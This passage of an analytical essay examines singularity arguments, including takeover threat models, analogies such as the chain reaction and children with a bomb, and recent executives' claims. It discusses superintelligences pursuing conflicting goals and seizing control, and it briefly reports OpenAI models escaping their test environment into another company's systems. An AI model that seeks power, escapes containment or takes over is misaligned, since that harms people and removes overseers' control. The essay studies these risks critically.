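4. Society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks.
5. Some further event then causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

None of these steps involves self-improvement. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, AI systems do handle their own maintenance and optimisation, but she mentions this only to explain why automation has not created many new jobs. By then nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and false information hinders repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

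Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted life everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic.

Her route therefore assumes the least about technology, since it needs no machine more capable than a person. But it requires the strongest assumption about the damage, and a defender of it must explain why billions of survivors, or even a few million, could never rebuild. A superintelligence that wanted to prevent recovery would explain this, but in the accumulative case nobody is trying to prevent it.

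### From superintelligence to extinction

Many people have expected an intelligence explosion and thought it would be wonderful. Thorstad recalls that a young Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 called reaching it "as fast as possible" the interim meaning of life. Chalmers considers a future in which people live on by uploading their minds to computers. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, reports Bostrom's view that AI could solve problems such as disease, hunger and even pain, or could take over and perhaps kill everyone. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, asks how people could make an intelligence explosion "survivable", which assumes that not every explosion would be fatal.

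Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, treats the steps as separate questions. They include whether people can build a superintelligence, whether they will, whether it will come to dominate the world, and whether a dominant machine would be kind or cruel. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming needs at least four more premises to conclude that it will cause human extinction:

| Premise | How it could be false |
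|---|---|
| The superintelligence pursues long-term goals of its own | It only answers questions or carries out short tasks |
| Those goals conflict with human welfare | Its designers give it the goals they intended |
| Nobody can stop it | Other machines, or people who use them, are strong enough to restrain it |
| It uses its power to kill everyone | It takes control but leaves people alive |

An intelligence explosion mainly supports the premise that nobody can stop the machine. It may also make the machine more likely to have goals that conflict with humanity's, since designers would have less time to find and correct mistakes. But if they got the goals right before the explosion began, a fast explosion could benefit humanity. As Bostrom notes, a more intelligent machine would be better at pursuing whatever goal its designers had given it. It would also have a reason to keep that goal.

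A superintelligence could also take control without killing people. It might kill them because they could interfere with its plans or because it wanted the resources they lived on. If it were so powerful that people posed no threat, it would have less reason to kill them for its own safety, though it might still want the resources. An argument for extinction therefore needs the premise that the superintelligence would kill people. An argument for existential risk does not, because permanent rule by a superintelligence could itself count as an existential catastrophe.

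### Policies that depend on the answer

If the danger comes mainly from an intelligence explosion, intervention matters most inside the few companies that could start one. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear nonproliferation rules. These controls would include international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it, and plans for responding quickly to emergencies. They would have to be ready beforehand, because a two-week takeoff would leave too little time to set up an international agency.

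She recommends a network of regulators who watch different sectors for accumulative risks and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence humans still have, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major business decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing the income that AI generates. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since any country that adopted them alone could fall behind the others.

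Neither set of measures deals with the danger the other is meant to address. A ban on automated AI research might prevent an intelligence explosion but still let existing systems take over offices, courts and police forces. A tax on AI profits would not stop a superintelligence that took control in two weeks. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes using both, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and wider monitoring of everything else.

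The views conflict on income support. Thorstad discusses "windfall clauses", which would require AI companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks these would be among the most urgent policies in the world if an intelligence explosion were coming, and still worthwhile if it were not. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also favours ensuring that people who lose their jobs can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that people need an income, but would add that it does not restore the influence they had when others needed their work.

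If machines may seek power, as Carlsmith expects, technical work on alignment matters with or without an intelligence explosion. It helps less with gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The possible combinations

The table shows that writers have described every combination of AGI, explosion and catastrophe. "AGI" here means that a machine equal to humans helps bring about the change. In the two rows with an explosion but no AGI, people with enhanced intelligence drive the explosion. This sense of "explosion" is wider than AI improving AI, but Carlsmith notes that an explosion could in principle involve non-artificial intelligence.

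| AGI | Explosion | Catastrophe | Who describes it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Bostrom, in 2014 | A superintelligence with the wrong goals takes over |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yudkowsky, in 2001 | Self-improving AI solves the world's worst problems |
| Yes | No | Yes | Kulveit and colleagues | Machines replace people until people have no influence |
| Yes | No | No | Kurzweil | AI improves along a smooth curve and people merge with it |
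| No | Yes | Yes | Vinge | Enhanced people set off a runaway, and humanity may die out |
| No | Yes | No | Good | Specially bred people bring explosive progress |
| No | No | Yes | Kasirzadeh | Damage from many ordinary AI systems builds up until society collapses |
| No | No | No | Vinge | Computer hardware stops improving, and a golden age follows |

Some of these placements are debatable. Thorstad counts Kurzweil among the optimists about the singularity hypothesis, but Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, which is too slow for the kind of explosion Bostrom feared. Carlsmith's argument could go in either row for catastrophe without an explosion, because the systems he describes have to beat people only at the tasks that bring power. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, Vinge's golden age would itself be an existential catastrophe if progress never resumed.

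## Analogies for cause, mechanism and consequence

Writers often explain these combinations of cause, mechanism and consequence with an analogy, such as a black hole, an atomic pile or a child with a bomb. Each comparison makes some parts of a scenario vivid and leaves others out. A reader may then accept a whole sequence of events even though the analogy supports only one step.

### The black hole and its horizon

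The black hole analogy comes from Vinge's opinion article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he calls the article "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He was thinking partly of science fiction, where he said anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

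Vinge's 1993 essay compares the Singularity to the rise of humankind and to an avalanche, which people can start with a small push but may not know how to steer. It also describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", but it doesn't mention black holes or event horizons.

People who use the analogy often confuse two parts of a black hole. The singularity is at the centre, where the theory of gravity gives infinite density and is no longer useful. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre that nothing can get back out of once it has crossed, and nobody outside can see what happens within. The theory still works at the horizon, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole might notice nothing unusual while crossing it.

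Vinge's 1983 sentence refers to the centre of a black hole, but a limit on what people can foresee is more like the horizon. Vinge partly accepted this in 1998, agreeing that someone who became more than human would see the singularity more properly as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" reminded him of earlier limits on foresight, which flexible human minds had coped with. This time he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

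An outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and nothing that crosses it can return. Eden uses the analogy in both senses, as a boundary that people cannot see past and as "a point of no return". But either property can occur without the other. For example, someone who enters a dark room cannot see what is ahead but can still walk out. The analogy makes it easy to assume that an unpredictable future is also irreversible. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", he could have meant that the future is unpredictable or that it is irreversible.

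The comparison with a black hole also makes the limit on knowledge seem total, although people outside a real black hole can measure its mass, electric charge and spin. The analogy offers no cause or mechanism for the technological change, since nothing in a collapsing star corresponds to machines that design better machines.

Physics shows that an infinity can come from the choice of coordinates rather than from the object they describe. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that his coordinates had produced it, and that only the singularity at the centre remains in all coordinates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, applies the distinction to AI. The average time between a machine's mistakes could reach infinity while its percentage of correct answers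 reached only 100. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean that a machine never failed at tasks of that kind, but the machine might still lack creativity or learn much more slowly than a person.

### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

In mathematics, a function has a singularity at a point where it stops behaving normally. Singularities come in several kinds. The function 1/x has a "pole" at zero because its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. The function e^(1/x), where e is about 2.718, has an "essential" singularity at zero.

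| x | 1/x | e^(1/x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 3.7 × 10^−44 |

The function e^(1/x) grows without bound as x approaches zero from above and shrinks toward zero as x approaches from below. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely many times, however close x stays to the singularity at x = 0. It therefore approaches neither a single value nor infinity.

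A growth curve such as 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at a point called a pole. If von Neumann used "essential singularity" in its technical sense, he meant a different kind of point, near which a function's behavior depends on the route of approach. The analogy would suit a technology that could lead to very different futures depending on small differences in how people developed it. But Ulam was recalling a conversation, and "essential" may have meant only "fundamental".

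Eden thinks the technological use of "singularity" comes from black holes rather than mathematics. He is right about Vinge's 1983 article, but his claim is much weaker for Ulam's 1958 sentence. Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, the sentence does not mention gravity, and "black hole" became a common name only in the late 1960s. Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" doesn't show which field he had in mind, because physicists also call a singularity "essential" if no change of coordinates removes it. Most likely, Ulam took his image from mathematics and Vinge took his from physics, which had borrowed the word from mathematics.

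In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that he and von Neumann had both expected an unknowable situation. They predicted much the same consequence, although Vinge had pointed out in 1993 that they expected it to have different causes.

### The chain reaction

A nuclear chain reaction illustrates cause, mechanism and consequence. The cause is fissile material, such as uranium, whose atoms can split when neutrons hit them. The mechanism is the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The consequence can be electricity from a reactor or the destruction of a city by a bomb.

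The key number is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The table starts with a million fissions and covers up to 1,000 generations.

| k | Fissions after 100 generations | Fissions after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366,000 | 43 |
| 0.9994 | 942,000 | 549,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1.0006 | 1.06 million | 1.82 million |
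| 1.01 | 2.7 million | 21 billion |

A nuclear chain reaction in which each fission causes an average of 1.01 more (k = 1.01) grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, while one with k = 0.99 almost dies out.

The two values closest to 1 come from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which describes the first atomic pile. Enrico Fermi's team built it by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team gradually withdrew the last control rod, a strip of wood covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

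After each of the early steps, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Some uranium atoms split without any outside neutron, so new chains were always starting. If 100 fissions begin this way in each generation and k is 0.99, the total settles at 10,000, where the 1 percent lost each generation equals the 100 added. At 0.9994 it settles at about 167,000, and at 1 or above it never settles. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. The radiation doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, with k at 1.0006.

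Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a regular, repetitive process can produce a sudden change. Someone who reasoned that 57 layers should behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. The year before, in his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he had compared an intelligence explosion to "a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". On this view, improvements in AI might die out for years and then multiply rapidly once each one led, on average, to slightly more than one other.

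A reader objected that Fermi had a precise mechanism and could test his predictions, whereas Yudkowsky had no model to quantify his own. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the same ignorance as a reason for alarm. If k had gone about 0.65 percent above 1, the pile could have run away too fast to control. Fermi's team had few of the safety measures expected today and avoided disaster because they understood the physics, but nobody understands AI nearly as well. Without a model, it is harder to predict an intelligence explosion, but also harder to know how close one is.

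*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) had long before likened giving someone an idea to sending a neutron into an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, since each idea they receive prompts less than one in reply on average, and he asked whether people could make a machine that was above it. His analogy is about ideas leading to more ideas, rather than improvements leading to more improvements as in Yudkowsky's. A machine could keep producing new ideas, such as chess openings, forever without getting any better at designing machines.

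### Speed, control and falling returns

The reaction grows only if k is above 1, and how fast it grows depends on both the size of k and the length of each generation. When k is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each generation took a month, doubling would take about 96 years at the same k. A self-sustaining process can therefore be slow, although the chain reaction analogy can suggest that it must be sudden.

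*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time", borrowed from chain reactions and similar processes, for the time one round of AI improvement takes. This could be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for a new way of making chips. The paper shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gain in each round. It argues that such shrinkage is unlikely because every kind of improvement probably has some minimum duration. But progress could still be dangerously fast without becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

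The analogy is useful mainly because it separates cause, mechanism and consequence. Most uranium stays in the ground and never takes part in a significant chain reaction. A chain reaction can heat water in a power station for decades without causing a disaster. A terrorist could cause a disaster without a chain reaction by using ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material over a city. These three cases correspond, in order, to AGI without an intelligence explosion, an intelligence explosion without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion.

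People can also understand a mechanism before they have its cause. The physicist Herbert Anderson, a member of Fermi's team, credits Leo Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years before Fermi built one. At the time, Szilard did not know which element would sustain it. Good similarly described an intelligence explosion that would start with a machine nobody had built.

Research differs from fission most in how k behaves. In fission, physics fixes k once engineers have chosen the materials and the design. Lamoreaux (2025), in *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere*, can therefore calculate a sphere's critical size from the condition that the number of neutrons inside stays constant. One uranium atom splits much like another, so as long as plenty of fuel remains, the millionth fission causes about as many new ones as the first. A discovery, however, can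 be made only once. Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers cannot repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code, but suggests that an observer taking a broad enough view might still see an average k for AI.

That average could fall as the easier ideas run out, for the same reasons that returns diminish in growth models. Suppose k starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.01 each round. The number of improvements per round would grow about sevenfold over the first twenty rounds, then shrink to below its starting level by the fortieth. The improvements already made would remain, so AI might still end up far ahead of people. But k could also rise if each system were a much better researcher than the last. The analogy doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because uranium atoms don't improve from one round to the next.

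### Goldfish, dogs and apes

Comparisons with animals mostly concern the consequence. Vinge compared people faced with a superhuman mind to goldfish. Hanson replied that people can think abstractly and goldfish cannot. He drew on the theory of computation, which sharply distinguishes general systems, which can work out an enormous range of results, from much more restricted ones. People are already general in this sense, so a more capable mind need not be as far beyond them as they are beyond a goldfish.

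This reply works well against the claim that people could understand nothing about such a mind, but it is less reassuring in practice. A person might be able to follow every step of an explanation but have no use for it because it would take ten thousand years to read. Hanson wrote in a message about the timing of the singularity that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

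The dog analogy in Vinge's 1993 essay is more useful. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He calls a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and a mind with deeper differences "strong superhumanity". Only the gap between people and strong superhumanity resembles the gap between goldfish and people. Faster computers alone would produce weak superhumanity, so evidence that machines are getting faster does not show that people will find them incomprehensible.

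Bostrom's comparison of humans with gorillas illustrates a loss of power. Both are primates, but humans dominate the planet while gorillas are close to extinction (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*). The comparison makes it plausible that a more intelligent species could endanger a less intelligent one without hating it. But gorillas did not create humans, choose humans' goals or test them beforehand. Treating the comparison as a forecast assumes that people's control over how they build AI will make no difference.

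The history of apes is also poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky guesses that one improvement in human ancestors led to another, but that natural selection did not speed up. He compares the process to walking at a constant rate and falling "up the stairs". On this account, a steady process can have a dramatic result. Sandberg, whom Eden quotes, attributes the human lead over other apes to a "tiny increment" in problem-solving ability and group coordination. If coordination mattered, raw intelligence explains only part of the lead.

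### Bombs, takeoffs and ladders

Bostrom compares humans facing a possible intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", in a passage that Khatchadourian quotes. The children do not know when it will go off, though they can hear a faint ticking. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that there are many children, each with a trigger, so the bomb could go off even if most of them are sensible.

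The image conveys the mismatch between people's power and their maturity, and the difficulty of getting everyone to stop. It also changes the meaning of "explosion". Good used the word for a mechanism that could end in Utopia or extermination, whereas a bomb's explosion is itself the harm. A reader who moves from one use to the other may conclude that rapid self-improvement is destructive by definition, which Bostrom does not believe. The ticking is also misleading, because a timer runs by itself, while AI research continues only as long as people, or machines they have set to work, keep doing it.

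"Takeoff" comes from aircraft and has the opposite weakness. It describes a change from one state to another without specifying what causes the change or where it ends. But an aircraft leaves the ground at a definite moment, while AI may pass human ability in different subjects years apart. The word also suggests a pilot and a destination. "Hard" and "soft" normally describe landings, and a hard landing does damage, so "hard takeoff" can sound like a disaster when it only means a fast takeoff.

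Many of these comparisons treat intelligence as a ladder, with goldfish near the bottom, then apes, then people, and room above them for machines. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject this view in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while AI has no body and no stake in anything. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails badly at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

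They are right that "surpassing humans" has no single meaning while humans and machines are each better at something. But a machine that outperformed every person in nearly every field, from drafting contracts to designing chips and planning campaigns, would be ahead however anyone weighted the fields. Chalmers also showed, in his restated argument, that an intelligence explosion does not require a ladder. Abandoning the ladder only removes the assumption that machines will reach the human level in everything at once and then improve in everything together.

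### Analogies that merge and analogies that separate

The table shows which roles each analogy fills.

| Analogy | Cause | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole | None | None | People cannot foresee or reverse what follows |
| Essential singularity | None | None | Outcomes differ wildly near one point |
| Chain reaction | Fissile material | Each fission sets off others | A reactor or a bomb |
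| Goldfish and apes | A more intelligent species | None | People lose understanding or power |
| Children with a bomb | Reckless people | None | Destruction |
| Takeoff | None | A passage from ground to air | None |
| Ladder | None | One climb through all abilities | Machines stand above people |

The analogies of the black hole, the bomb, the apes and the ladder make it easier to treat the singularity, AGI and existential risk as one idea. The ladder makes human-level AI look like a brief stage on the way to superintelligence. The apes connect superintelligence with the loss of human power, the black hole makes that loss seem irreversible, and the bomb makes it seem deadly. None of these analogies provides evidence for the next step, but together they can feel like a complete argument.

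The chain reaction and takeoff analogies support treating mechanism and consequence separately, because a chain reaction can power a reactor or detonate a bomb, and an aircraft that takes off can land safely or crash. The essential singularity analogy separates unpredictability from endless growth. These analogies show that cause, mechanism and consequence can occur separately, but not that they will in the case of AI. Uranium ore and a finished bomb's core both contain fissile material, but in the bomb the steps from cause to consequence follow almost automatically.

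Someone who thinks AGI would be like the bomb can use the chain-reaction analogy to claim that k would be above 1, each generation would be short, and nobody would have a working control rod. An opponent can dispute each of these claims separately, which is much harder with the black hole analogy.

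## Claims that the singularity has begun, and what would count as evidence

Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have announced that the singularity is near or already here. Such claims are hard to check because people can cite almost any rapid growth as evidence afterwards. In 1998 the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's idea, noted that people tend to focus on whichever trend is about to peak. They had focused on population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and later computer memory and speed. To illustrate the problem with extrapolating such trends, he recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

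### Tests proposed in advance

A test chosen before the results are known is harder to adjust to fit them, and Vinge's 1993 essay listed several symptoms that people should see as the Singularity approached. Other creative people would come to have trouble imagining the future, as science fiction writers already did. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work until only a small elite did anything truly productive. Radical ideas would also become commonplace faster. Vinge recalled that they took decades to spread in the 1960s, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

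These signs would suggest that the singularity is approaching, not that it has arrived, and Vinge gave no thresholds for them. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions thousands of recent job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Vinge expected this kind of job loss, but thousands of jobs are a tiny part of an American workforce of more than 150 million, and earlier waves of automation eliminated jobs without leading to superhuman minds.

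Chislenko wrote that if the singularity is the point at which people can no longer predict how civilisation will develop, then "for most people, this Singularity point has already arrived", because most had never tried to understand the change. This is essentially Bostrom's objection to the prediction horizon, since the date depends on whose predictions count.

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, offered numerical tests for the singularity, which he treated as a time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, businesses produce things with labour and with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves at a steady rate. If businesses can easily substitute computers for people, computers account for more and more of production. If the effective amount of information capital grows by 20 percent a year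 and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by about 6 percent a year when computers account for 30 percent of production, and by about 18 percent when they account for 90 percent. The economy also uses its extra output to make more computers, which speeds growth up further.

In one simulation, with computers improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the chart's range after about seventy years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. His singularity therefore does not require AI that improves AI. It is also not a disaster for workers, whose wages were growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

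Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses can easily replace labour with capital (an "elasticity of substitution" above 1) | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
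| Capital takes a growing share of income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| The stock of capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | The share rose | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show gains that official figures for the computers themselves have missed | No broad sign of such gains | Negative |

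Even the two positive trends were slow. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If the trend since 2000 continued, the share would pass that level around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

At 20 percent a year, an economy doubles in less than four years. The American economy was growing nowhere near that fast in late 2026, which counts strongly against an economic singularity. The growth rate is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few AI companies and take years to show up in national statistics.

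### Altman's three statements

Altman has placed humanity past the edge of the singularity, then inside it, and then just before it.

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, and the use of AI in AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He seems to use "singularity" to mean accelerating change, driven partly by AI that helps to improve AI.

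An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so no point corresponds to an event horizon, and someone could have written much the same thing in 1985. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the post self-contradictory and complains that it never defines the term.

A lasting slowdown in AI would refute the claim about acceleration. Altman's post also contains forecasts that people can check sooner. He expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and they have. As one example, Sanders describes Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet. But a correct forecast about insights does not show that anyone has passed a point of no return.

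On 25 July 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News took this to mean that AI could now improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) took it to mean that AI had surpassed humans. Altman's remarks fit the second reading better. He said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch, not very seriously, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were talking about superintelligent AI.

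On that reading, he would be wrong if people still beat machines at a wide range of work. Four months later, METR found such work in tasks that depend on judgement. On ABC's reading, the test would be whether AI research could carry on without people, and OpenAI's staff were still setting the company's research priorities that autumn.

The third statement came in a 6 December episode of *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports Altman saying that the "SF crowd" (people in San Francisco's technology industry) was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Here he seems to mean a prediction horizon. He said that once models are much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly, and he would not make a confident prediction about 2029.

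He did make other predictions. He thought the order of inventions would be very unpredictable but that "the trend seems certain", and he expected the common cold to become a thing of the past. If these forecasts come true, the horizon will have hidden the details but not the general direction. Accurate, detailed forecasts for 2029 would also count against a horizon. But he gave no date for the singularity, so its failure to arrive by any particular year cannot prove that this was not its eve.

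A point that had already passed in 2025 cannot still be just ahead in 2026. The most charitable reading is that Altman meant two different things: a process of acceleration that had started by 2025, and a level of intelligence that machines had not yet reached in December 2026. His July statement still does not fit, unless he was describing the process again.

Altman also told the podcast that AI would lower prices so much that GDP might fall even as people became much better off. Nordhaus's tests still apply to this claim, because economists adjust output for falling prices, and the gain should appear in the adjusted figures unless statisticians are missing it. Nordhaus found evidence of missed gains in several sectors, including mobile phones, but no broad sign of them across the economy. Larger missed gains could have appeared since, but Altman would have to say where to look for them,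 for example in the number of colds people catch.

### Musk's singularity

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, made the claim earlier and has repeated it more often. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

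This definition combines a process, a level of ability and a consequence. Evidence that people could still stop or reverse the development of AI would refute the part about no return. Musk's own forecast in the same month cast doubt on the part about intelligence. He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year, and no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), which implies that AI had not yet surpassed human intelligence in that sense. His forecast will have failed if experts in important fields still outperform every AI system at the end of 2027.

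At the end of January he wrote of "just the very early stages of the singularity", in response to a post about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Fortune (2026) quotes his next sentence, that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. By that measure the early stages could last a very long time. Humanity could use ten thousand times as much energy as it does now and still be below a billionth, and at 2 percent growth a year that increase would take more than 450 years.

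In July he gave different evidence, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026): "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but it was also true when a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997. If being superhuman at many things is enough, the singularity began decades ago, and someone could refute his claim only by showing that machines are superhuman at few things.

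On 22 November Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", and then "Welcome to the Singularity". *Elon Musk claims technological singularity has begun* (Young, 2026) reports that he also welcomed people to the singularity that day because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. A much safer car is superhuman in one domain at most, whereas the claim about superintelligence covers virtually every domain, which makes it far stronger and much easier to refute. METR's November results on tasks that depend on judgement are already evidence against it.

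Musk believed that people were already in the singularity but would probably keep control for some years. *Elon Musk on AI*, by the forum user SmokingJoe (2026), summarises a July interview in which Musk told *The Economist* that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten.

Electrek (2026) notes that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and argues that such claims help connect Tesla with enthusiasm for AI. Marcus thinks that outlandish claims are part of a chief executive's job. Musk's poor record and financial motive are good reasons not to accept his claims on his word alone, but they don't show that the claims are false. Settling that still requires comparing machines with people.

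### Hassabis in the foothills

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and now its chair, made a more careful claim when he ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) asked him about the phrase in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, and Hassabis said that he took the singularity to mean "the era that we're in". He probably meant the period leading up to AGI and through it, since he added that he had wanted to be honest about his thinking on AGI. Taken literally, his definition would apply to any era.

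In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said he chose them because he wanted governments and economists to take AI more seriously. In the same interview, he said that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", but that systems were not yet improving on their own.

In June he made a testable version of the claim. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills of the singularity, and that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. The first prediction will have been wrong if life in 2036 is much like life in 2026.

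Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI itself by giving an AI system only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). He objects that the standard tests reward better performance on narrow tasks, and he argues that AGI should be capable of original thought. In May he forecast AGI around 2030, or possibly 2029. By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

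The Einstein test has a clear pass mark, and a system that passed would be hard to dismiss as a collection of other people's answers. But almost no human could pass it, so it sets a far higher standard than matching ordinary people at most cognitive tasks. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models learn from, and a system might fail for lack of training data.

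### The critics' tests

Many commentators discussed Altman's July claim alongside a security incident that month, in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Critics judged the claim by their own criteria.

Riemer and Peter hold that a singularity requires AI to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence. They say today's systems do neither. Developers freeze a language model's parameters before anyone uses it, so the model learns nothing lasting from what it does. To produce a more capable model, people have to start another training run, with new data and a great deal of computing power.

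Fixed parameters are a good argument against the idea that present models rewrite themselves. They are a weaker argument against recursive self-improvement in the looser sense, which can involve people and happen from one generation of models to the next. A lathe does not change while it runs, but engineers can use it to make parts for a better lathe. Riemer and Peter accept that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them. The question is how much this speeds up the development of the next generation, which cannot be determined from the fact that parameters are fixed.

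Their second requirement conflicts with their own view that nobody can meaningfully rank AI and people by intelligence. If that view is right, no machine could meet the requirement, so evidence about current models is irrelevant. They also write that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they attribute to Vinge's 1993 essay, but Vinge used the word in at least four ways there.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in the singularity people would lose control of AI, and AI would set "its own goals and intents" and be able to sustain itself. He thought the second part had not happened at all.

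Jackson's test is about danger more than progress. Under this test, the singularity would not have begun if AI made a century of discoveries in a year while people stayed in charge. It also would not have begun in the case Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people lose their influence to machines that only do what their owners ask. Because those machines never set their own goals, the test would miss a loss of control that might be permanent.

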